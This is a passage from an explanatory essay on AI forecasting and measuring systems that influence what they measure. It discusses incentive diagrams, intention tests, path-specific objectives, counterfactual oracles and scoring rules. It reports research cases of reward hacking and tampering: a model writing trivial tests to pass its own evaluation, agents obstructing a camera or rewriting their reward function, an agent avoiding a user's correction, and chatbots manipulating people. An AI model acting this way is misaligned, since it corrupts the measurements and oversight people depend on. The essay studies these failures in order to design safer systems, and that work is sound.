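| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation thus had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. But the two groups probably heard very different amounts of argument, because the hidden persuasion had to wait until people mentioned the policy, while the open conversation was about nothing else. The result therefore doesn't show that concealment weakens an argument. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through open persuasion.

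That reassurance is weaker for measuring systems. A chatbot that conducts an opinion poll or asks patients about their symptoms already has people talking about the quantity it measures, and hidden influence may be much stronger in such focused conversations. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised experiment with 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful choices, even when the chatbots weren't told which tactics to use.

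A small average effect on people's opinions can also have a large effect on the probability of an outcome. Suppose a forecaster expects half of voters to support a proposal in a referendum, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If a widely used chatbot moved the expected share to 51%, the chance of the proposal passing would rise from 50% to about 63%. The field experiment did not test this, because its chatbot argued against each person's own view instead of pushing everyone in one direction.

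Telling people about an attempt to persuade them does not seem to protect them much. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which AI reduces people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. This reduction was an estimated 1.8 points smaller than with the ordinary version, with an interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. When the AI had no instruction to persuade but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points. Only a version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief much less.

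Facts also seem to explain much of AI's advantage over human persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI reliably out-persuaded experts, including world championship debaters. Its advantage came largely from producing more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

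A rule that forbids only hidden influence would therefore still allow the larger effect in the field experiment. A system could even comply by announcing its influence. If a polling chatbot said "I will now try to change your mind" and then did so with accurate arguments, every respondent would know about the influence, but the poll would still measure opinion after the chatbot's persuasion. For measurement, it matters more whether the person who uses the poll knows about the persuasion, because that person could discard the answers or try to correct for the effect.

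A ban on falsehood would achieve more, at least where the aim is to make people believe something untrue. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which AI models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far worse at raising it. Such a ban would not stop the bank forecaster, because publishing its forecast makes the forecast accurate.

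### Whether to include a ban on manipulation

A ban on manipulation is not enough to protect a measurement, since it lets the delivery forecaster postpone a van through the booking system and the bank forecaster start a run. Whether it is needed depends on what else the rule forbids. It would be redundant under a total ban on influence, because any manipulation that changes the measured quantity is already influence, and manipulation that changes neither the quantity nor the report does not spoil the measurement, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

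A system like the hospital alarm cannot be useful under a total ban on influencing what it measures, so its rule needs an exception for effects it has through nurses' decisions. With only that exception, the alarm could still exaggerate the danger or sound until exhausted nurses gave in. A clause against manipulation would limit the exception to decisions that nurses make with accurate information and without undue pressure. The clause could list forbidden methods, such as false figures and repeated alarms that add no information, without waiting for philosophers to agree on a definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation.

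One objection is that manipulation sometimes helps people. An alarm that reported 95% for a patient whose risk was 80% might bring more nurses and save lives. Many philosophers think manipulation is only presumptively wrong, meaning that a large enough benefit can justify it, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A hospital might accept that argument once, but routinely inflating the figure would ruin the alarm as a measuring system, because the figure would be false and nurses who noticed the pattern would start to discount it.

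Even with this clause, the exception would cover the bank forecast if the rule extended it to everyone who reads a report. Depositors who withdraw their money after seeing an accurate 70% forecast make an informed decision, as the nurses do. To treat the two systems differently without a judgment about which outcomes are good, a rule would have to depend on why each system gave the report it did.

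## Influence that the system aims at

A rule that judges influence by the system's reasons would permit a storm warning that happens to empty the harbour, but it would forbid a forecasting system from postponing a van because a late delivery raises its score. To apply such a rule to software, an examiner needs a definition of "because" that doesn't depend on whether the software has a mind. One way is to draw a diagram of what the system can affect and what it gains from, then look for effects that lead to a gain.

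### A diagram of the bank-run forecaster

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two special kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, stands for what the agent chooses, and a utility node, usually a diamond, stands for what it maximises. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. For the newspaper's bank-run forecaster, the forecast is the decision, the score is the utility, and the arrows are:

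- finances → forecast, because the system sees the bank's accounts
- finances → run
- forecast → withdrawals → run
- forecast → score
- run → score

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has one over a variable X if it gains or loses utility through its own effect on X. Let U be its utility and d some alternative decision. Then U with the subscript X_d is the utility the agent would get if it kept its actual decision but X took the value it would have had under d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

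E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take account of what the agent knows when it decides.

In the newspaper example, the best-scoring forecast was a 100% chance of a run, which made the true chance 94.6% and had an expected score of 0.892. If the forecast stayed at 100% but the run happened only 10% of the time, as it would after a forecast of 10%, the expected score would fall to −0.8. The forecast's effect on the run therefore contributes to the score, so there is a control incentive on the run.

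A graphical test often makes the calculation unnecessary. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility. Here the path is forecast → withdrawals → run → score. Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers. A path means that some numbers would create an incentive, but the actual ones may not, so confirming an incentive still requires the calculation.

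The path has to start at the decision because an agent could benefit from controlling many things that it can't affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Similarly, the bank forecaster might score better if it could control the bank's finances, but no arrow leads from its forecast to them.

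### Removing the incentive but not the influence

Deleting the arrow from the run to the score removes the incentive to influence the run. Suppose the newspaper asks analysts to write down their estimate before publication and scores the forecast against that estimate. The score then no longer depends on whether a run happens. But readers still see the forecast, so the arrows from the forecast to the withdrawals and from the withdrawals to the run remain. If the system correctly predicts that the analysts will say 70%, it publishes 70%, and the chance of a run becomes 71.8%, compared with 8.1% after a forecast of 0%. The system's forecast has changed the chance of a run by about 64 percentage points, even though this change does not improve its score.

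Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose a similar change for a system that recommends posts. If the system earns a reward for each click, it may gain by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because emotional users can be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The system then has no incentive to change the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to choose posts with many predicted clicks.

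This works only if the diagram is right. Everitt, Carey and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click, not what they would click after the recommendations have changed their opinions. The same problem arises with the newspaper's analysts. If they read last week's forecast before writing this week's estimate, there is a path from forecast to estimate to score, and a system that maximises its score over several weeks has an incentive to influence them.

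Everitt, Carey and colleagues reply that the causal relationships often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. That is true of the arrow from the run to the score, since the newspaper decides how to score forecasts, but less true of what analysts read or how depositors react.

The test depends on how each system earns its reward, which the descriptions of the five cases do not specify. The table assumes that each system is scored by comparing its report with a later outcome or reading.

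| Case | Path that creates an incentive | A change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank forecast | Forecast → withdrawals → failure → score | Score it against an estimate that it cannot affect |
| Delivery forecast | Email → booking → delivery → score | Remove its access to email and bookings |
| Greenhouse report | Lamp → thermometer → score | Score it against a thermometer that the lamp cannot reach |
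| Hospital alarm | Alarm → treatment → patient → score | Score it against the risk without treatment |
| Evaluator | Grades → next model → later grades → score | Reward each round of grading separately |

A rule against these incentives, like a ban on influence, has to cover the thermometer as well as the air, because in the greenhouse example the system's influence runs only through the thermometer. In the hospital example, removing the incentive means the system gains nothing from altering the patient's condition, but nurses can still act on the alarm. A ban on influence could not allow that. Removing the incentive would also permit the bank forecast, if the system earned nothing from the failure it caused.

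### Intending an outcome

A control incentive describes what an optimal agent would gain from influencing, but a rule might instead concern why a system made a particular choice. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In the simplest version of Ward and colleagues' refinement, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good were the outcome guaranteed under it.

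In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway. But he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would happen, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Some choices have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes Y that accounts for the choice. If π is the policy the agent followed and π′ is an alternative, the main condition is

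E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y as it would have been under π].

No smaller set may satisfy the condition, so side effects such as the charity's newsletter are excluded. Ward and colleagues also restrict intended outcomes to those the agent believes it can influence, and they object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lacks this restriction. Suppose a video app earns most when a user falls asleep with it running, but can't make anyone fall asleep. The older definition implies that the app intends only the viewing that happens while the user is asleep.

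The delivery forecaster clearly intends the delay. It postponed the van and predicted a late delivery, but it could have made the same prediction without postponing the van. If the delivery were going to be late anyway, that would score just as well.

The bank forecast is harder because the same report both causes and predicts the run. If every possible report counts as an alternative, the intention test gives the same answer as the test for a stable report, since both check whether another report would score better with the original report's effect held fixed. By the intention test, the system intended the run if it published 100%, but not if it published 90%, which is a fixed point.

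A ban on intended influence would therefore allow the forecaster to choose 90% over 10% because its scoring rule gives higher scores when a run is likely. But the forecaster fails the control-incentive test, because its score depends on its effect on the run.

One way to repair the intention test is to add an alternative in which the system submits 90% for scoring without publishing it. If a run were just as likely without publication, this private report would score as well as the public one. So if the system publishes because the private report would in fact score worse, it now counts as intending to affect the run. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intention depends on which alternatives one considers. In their example, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results, but compared with another job at the same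 pay, he intends only to impress her.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

An examiner usually can't inspect the model of the world that a language model uses, if it has one. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which the examiner guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. Under their assumptions, the test agrees with the definition based on the agent's beliefs if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only to gain utility.

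Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

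In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", so the test also detects intermediate steps.

The last demonstration shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. But the added sentence also named the explosive in English, which may have changed what GPT-4 recognised in the text or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The demonstrations used only a few prompts, and Ward and colleagues note that small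 changes of wording can alter a model's response.

An examiner could use the same method on the delivery forecaster by telling it that another system has already postponed the van. If the forecaster stops writing to the depot but still predicts that the van will be late, that is evidence that it wrote to cause the delay. The examiner should also try a message of similar length and wording that leaves the van on schedule, to check that the forecaster is responding to the guarantee that the van will be late and not to a longer prompt.

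### Means and side effects

The doctrine of double effect is an older rule in ethics about intended harm. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state it, an action with good and bad effects is permissible if the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and if the good effects outweigh the bad.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. People typically judge diverting the trolley less acceptable in the variant, where hitting the man is the means of saving the others.

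Under the formal definition, whether the person who pulls the lever intends the man's death can depend on the model's variables. If "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, the person intends the collision but not the death, because the trolley would also stop if the man survived the collision. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence on the model. If a rule about measurement uses this definition, someone other than the system's developer should check the variables, because a developer could make an intended effect look like a side effect by splitting it into two variables.

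The doctrine's last condition would also apply to some influence that an incentive rule permits. Suppose a system earns a fixed fee for forecasting bank failures, and it publishes an accurate 70% forecast that starts a run. The system gains nothing from the run, but the doctrine still permits the forecast only if informing depositors was worth the bank's failure. Someone then has to judge which outcomes are better, and a rule about reasons was supposed to avoid that judgement.

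### Path-specific objectives

Designers can leave the gains from a system's influence out of its objective instead of forbidding the system to exploit that influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general method for variables they call delicate. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs, for which there may be no ethical ranking, and market prices, which it may be illegal to influence deliberately. Many measured quantities are delicate because the people who want a measurement don't want the measuring system to have a preferred answer.

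The method has four steps:

1. Mark the delicate variable Z in the causal influence diagram.
2. Choose a default action ā and estimate how Z would develop if the system took it.
3. Calculate the utility of each possible action a as if Z had developed in that default way, while everything else responds to a.
4. Choose the action with the highest utility on this calculation.

If Z_ā is the default course of Z, the system maximises E[U(a, Z_ā)] instead of E[U(a, Z_a)]. The real Z still responds to whatever the system does, but the objective does not include that response.

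For the hospital alarm, the delicate variable could be the nurses' treatment, with no treatment as the default. The calculation then scores each possible alarm against the 80% risk of an untreated patient, so the best report is 80%. Nurses can still read the report and save the patient. For the newspaper, the best report is 10% if the default is a forecast of 10%, and 90% if the default is 90%, so the designer still has to choose the default.

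Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate the default. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy that the designers trust. If that is too hard, designers can use a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, or hold it at its present value. In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action the system is choosing, because that dependence would restore the incentive. They also note that experiments cannot generally identify these effects over more than one time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

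Their first example is a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent holds it at its present value in its calculations. It therefore expects the short route to stay blocked and takes the long one. The agent will still take the short route if the person falls into the river for some other reason.

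The second example is a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and the simulation periodically replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. Ordinary training gradually encouraged predictable users to visit more often and develop still more predictable tastes. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but they did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat.

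### Tampering with the reward

The same diagrams can show when an agent gains by changing how people measure its success. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent may change the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or it may change the information that goes into that program. The greenhouse system changes the information when it warms the thermometer.

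A grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates changes to the reward function. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but its reward function at first favours rocks by mistake. The function is corrected if the agent visits a user. The agent can also change the function by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. In the diagram, the path runs from the agent's action through its future reward function to its future reward.

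One remedy is to have the agent judge plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing directly from rewriting a future one. But if the agent takes into account that its later self will follow a changed reward function, it has a reason to prevent the change. In the example, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its later self will keep the present function, it has no reason to avoid the correction, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

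Even this result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. An evaluator with published grading criteria would break this assumption, because other developers might change their models to suit the criteria.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world as a way to address tampering with information. In one version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The pictures raise a reward based on the camera image, but they need not raise one based on the agent's beliefs, since the agent can remember putting them there. In the greenhouse, the scoring program would score the report against the system's own estimate of the air temperature, which takes account of the lamp. The program would have to interpret that estimate correctly, and a system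 that also controlled the heating could still gain by making the air temperature easier to predict.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

All these incentives are properties of optimal policies, but developers have to work with whatever policy training produces. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of whether removing an incentive changes a language model's behaviour. Its method trains a model to choose each step for its immediate reward only. That reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, but not what actually happens later. Using the definition from *Agent Incentives*, the paper proves that an agent trained this way has no control incentive over later states and rewards, while an ordinary agent has one over all of them.

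In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With the new method, it earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training had let the model gain from influencing its own evaluation, and the new method removed that gain.

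A simpler experiment involved tampering with a sensor. An agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when a block went in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block so that they could score twice, but agents that optimised one step at a time did not.

The benefit depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's judgement. In another task, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the job and then scoring the result, and the model learned to exploit the copy. They also stress that their method removes only the incentive that training provides, so a model might still tamper because of a "character" it acquired in some other way.

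A trained system can also lack an aim that its reward encouraged. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent rewarded for reaching a coin at the far right of a video game level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the far right, because it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than the coin.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap between incentives and behaviour in language models. The internal activity of Qwen2.5's base version strongly represented which action had the better payoff in a game, but the model's choices reflected this only weakly. Pushing the activity towards the action with the better payoff had weak and selective effects on the choices of the models tested. The incentives were game payoffs rather than control incentives, but the result is a reason not to infer what a model will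 do from what it would gain.

Testing behaviour directly is therefore useful. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that places language-model agents in simulated workplaces where a shortcut would help with the task. One comparison permits an action in two situations but makes it useful in only one. If the agent takes the action more often when it is useful, usefulness affects its behaviour, because permission is the same in both situations. A similar test of the delivery forecaster could permit it to change bookings and vary whether its score depends on the delivery.

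Researchers still use the diagrams themselves. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses them to represent decisions such as whether a coding agent should run a script, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

### Influence without an incentive

The most serious objection to a rule based on incentives is that a system may disturb a quantity it has no incentive to disturb. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. A bank is not stable in this sense if its depositors will panic at a forecast.

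Such side effects can also be systematic. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt cite an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman that a system may push a delicate variable in a consistent direction without an incentive to do so, if the variable carries information about what the system is rewarded for. For example, the posts that interest a user most might also radicalise them. A recommender that selected posts only for interest would then consistently radicalise its users, even without an incentive to do so.

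One reply is that removing the incentive still removes the system's reason to search for new ways to influence the quantity. A forecaster that gains from late deliveries has a reason to try causing delays by telephone when its email stops working, a reason that an indifferent forecaster lacks. Designers can then look for the side effects of the system's ordinary work, which may be easier than anticipating every plan a capable system could devise. But they still need a separate limit on those side effects.

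Indifference also gives the forecaster no reason to refrain from influencing deliveries. If a depot manager asks the indifferent forecaster to postpone a van, nothing in its objective counts against doing so. The designer could add a penalty whenever a delivery time departs from a baseline, but that would put the delivery time back on a path from the decision to the utility. The forecaster would again have an incentive to control what it measures. If traffic delayed a van, for example, it could reduce its penalty by cancelling another stop to get the van back on schedule. A penalty for contacting the depot would avoid this because it depends on the action rather than the delivery time, but this approach would cover only the actions that the designer had thought to list.

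## Asking about a world where the report had no effect

A developer can change the question instead of penalizing actions, so that the right answer no longer depends on the report. The developer can ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, or ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond to it.

### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a version called the counterfactual oracle, which works as follows:

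1. The system gives an answer o to a question about a quantity F.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, which happens with some small probability ε.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the system gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic process waits for the outcome and pays the system a proper score, S(F, o).

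Let I be 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then

R = I × S(F, o),

and its expected value is

ε × (expected value of S(F, o) when nobody reads o).

An answer that nobody reads cannot affect F. Because the scoring rule is proper, the system does best by giving its true expectation of F in a world where the answer goes unread.

Suppose the bank forecaster works this way with an erasure rate of 1%. As before, the bank's chance of failing is 5% without a forecast and 70% after a forecast of 70%. Under the quadratic score, the expected rewards are:

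| Report | Reward if people read it | Expected score if erased | Expected reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.905 | 0.00905 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.060 | 0.00060 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.900 | −0.00900 |

A forecast of 70% would start a run in 99 weeks out of 100, but the system gets no reward in those weeks. In the remaining week nobody reads the forecast, so the chance of failure stays at 5% and 70% is a bad forecast. Under ordinary scoring, the same forecast had an expected score of 0.58. The rewards in the table are tiny, but the developer can multiply them all by 100 without changing which forecast is best.

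Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because it was predicting what the companies would have earned without a forecast. If the developer had instead kept retraining a forecaster on published results, its forecast for the company that would have earned 6 would have settled at 10.5, which would have been correct and would have raised the company's profit by three quarters.

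The design works only if the answer is the system's sole means of influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system cannot act in any other way and cannot manipulate the automatic scoring. The delivery forecaster violates the first assumption. It can postpone the van before the draw and still earn a high score for predicting the delay if the draw erases its forecast. The greenhouse system violates the second assumption if the scoring process uses the thermometer beside the lamp.

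### What erasure costs

A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody heard its answer. That suits the hospital alarm, since nurses need to know the risk to an untreated patient. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. But a driver who asks how long a trip will take wants an estimate that accounts for other drivers' reactions to the traffic forecast. If a forecast of a jam sends everyone else down another road, the counterfactual estimate will be much too high.

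An honest answer can also do damage. If a weak bank has a 30% chance of failing when nobody publishes a forecast, a counterfactual oracle will report 30%, and depositors who see that figure may panic. Like the indifferent delivery forecaster, the system has no reason to avoid causing a panic.

The quality of the answers people read depends on what happens when an answer is erased before anyone reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody still tests the treatment after an erasure. For the hospital alarm, erasure leaves some patients without an alarm. If the hospital erases 100 of 10,000 alarms and nurses treat none of those 100 patients, 80 of them deteriorate instead of 26.

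Scored answers are also rare. A system that forecasts each week whether one bank will fail, with an erasure rate of 1%, gets a score about once every two years. If the chance of failure is 5% each time, it gets a score for an actual failure about once every 38 years. Asking about many banks helps, because one erasure can cover many questions and the reward can be the sum of their scores. Erasure would waste more work in the evaluator's case, since the developer would have to discard the grades for a whole training run.

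*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in more familiar terms. The erased answers are the training examples, picked at random while the system is in use. A developer could therefore erase answers often while the system is learning and less often once people rely on it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People then read every real answer, and no patient misses an alarm. But the answers depend on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them, and there are no real erasures to check them against.

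Several counterfactual oracles can undermine one another. Suppose two newspapers each use one to forecast the same bank's failure, and each erases 1% of its forecasts by its own random draw. When the first paper erases a forecast, readers almost always still see the second paper's. If the second has been publishing 70%, and that is enough to raise the chance of failure to 70%, the first system's best answer is

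0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 69%.

The second system then learns from weeks in which people read a forecast of about 69%. Each system's forecasts can keep the other's high, even though neither system gains from a bank failure. If both papers used the same random draw, they would erase their forecasts at the same time, and the best answer for each system would be 5%. For a related reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle expects this, its answer will account for people reading the second oracle's answer.

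The choice of imagined world matters too, as *underspecification of oracle ai* points out. Suppose the question is about a world where the system does not exist, rather than one where nobody reads its answer. People in that world might build another oracle and ask it the same question, so the answer would again depend on a forecast that somebody reads.

### A forecast for each response

A conditional forecast gives the outcome for each possible response, not only for the case where nobody responds. The hospital alarm could report an 80% chance of deterioration if nurses do nothing and a 20% chance if they treat the patient. In the hospital where nurses treat every patient whose alarm shows more than 50%, no single number could be correct, but this pair is correct whatever the nurses do.

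Boeken and colleagues state the condition for this exactly. Let F be the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome. The outcome given the response is forecast-invariant if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only the causal graph, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the graph guarantees that the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once we know how people responded. Roughly, every path from the forecast to the outcome has to run through the response, and the response and the outcome must not share a hidden cause. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts when they predict global temperatures under different scenarios for air pollution.

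The condition can fail if the list of responses is too vague. Hudson describes a diner who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy the food may lead them to order something cheap, so it still influences the outcome. A separate forecast for each dish would prevent this influence.

Conditional forecasts work less well for the bank, where the response is what thousands of depositors do. A forecaster could publish a 90% chance of failure if depositors withdraw a tenth of their money and a 3% chance if they don't. Both figures might be correct, but depositors who read them might withdraw their money in case others do. The forecast would then influence which condition came about.

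### Forecasts that nobody can test

A single decision maker can avoid that problem but takes only one action, and so never finds out whether the forecasts for the other actions were right. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this.

In their example, a decision maker, whom economists call the principal, chooses between two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The principal takes whichever action the forecaster says is more likely to succeed, and pays the forecaster by the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

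| Forecasts for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | True chance of success | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | 1 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 20% and 25% | 2 | 25% | −0.56 |

The forecaster scores higher by persuading the principal to take the worse action, because its outcome is easier to predict. The forecast for action 2 is correct, and nobody tests the false forecast for action 1. The lie also scores higher under the Brier score, at −0.19 compared with −0.25 for honesty.

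Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single forecaster if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule that favoured some outcomes might solve it, but the designer would have to decide in advance how good each outcome is.

A false forecast can cause deaths. In Hudson's hospital example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecaster gives a single forecast, it scores best by reporting exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care. Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't fix this by itself, because the forecaster can honestly report a 90% risk without the care and falsely report a higher risk with it. The patients then go without the care, and the forecaster's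 expected quadratic score is 0.82, compared with 0.68 if it had reported both risks honestly and they had received it.

Markets have the same weakness. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire one of two developers and uses a market to forecast whether each would finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has an incentive to push B's figure below 70% so that the manager hires A.

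In these examples the forecaster lies only about the action that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can also reward lies about the action that people do take. Suppose every nearly correct forecast leads people to choose an action whose outcome is hard to predict. A false forecast may then score better if it leads them to an action whose outcome is easier to predict, even though people can see that the forecast was wrong. So even when forecast-invariance ensures that a correct answer exists, a forecaster may not gain by giving it.

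### Random choice and other repairs

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the principal to take every action with some positive probability and to divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Let d(a) be the probability of action a, and s(a) the forecaster's expected ordinary score if the principal takes it. The expected payment is

Σₐ d(a) × [s(a) / d(a)] = Σₐ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest report now has an expected score of −0.69 − 0.56, or about −1.26. Reporting 20% for action 1 lowers the expected score to about −1.48, whether the principal takes action 1 in 99% of cases or in 1%.

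Chen and colleagues prove that a strict incentive to be honest about everything requires the principal to give every action a nonzero probability. If the principal never takes some action, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment for any report, so no payment rule can make honesty the uniquely best choice for both. The payments can also become very large. An action with a probability of one in a thousand multiplies the score by a thousand, and this multiplier grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

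Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action because a random draw tells them to. They may also not know the exact probability of each choice, and a system trained this way needs a huge number of examples if some of the probabilities are tiny. The intensive care unit would have to withhold care from a few patients at random, much as the hospital with erased alarms does.

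Boeken and colleagues offer two alternatives that don't require random choice. One pays the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the principal and adds an accuracy score too small to make a worse action more attractive. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose the forecaster gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus an accuracy score of 0.2 × (1 − (x − p)²), where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure and p is the forecast for the action taken. The expected payment is then 0.65 for honesty and about 0.41 for the lie. Honesty pays more because the better action is worth 0.25 more to the principal, while the accuracy score can add at most 0.2.

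The drawback is that the forecaster now has a stake in the result, as with a bonus for punctual deliveries. That may be acceptable for an adviser, but not for a system that is only supposed to measure.

Boeken and colleagues' other alternative removes the reward for easy questions. Like the quadratic score, the expected Brier penalty has one part for the error in the report, (p − q)², and one for the uncertainty of the world, q(1 − q), where p is the report and q the true chance. The principal can't subtract the second part directly without knowing q, but can estimate the first from several similar cases. If there are n cases in which people took the same action, and the event happened in a share q̂ of them, the penalty is

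(q̂ − p)² − q̂(1 − q̂) / (n − 1).

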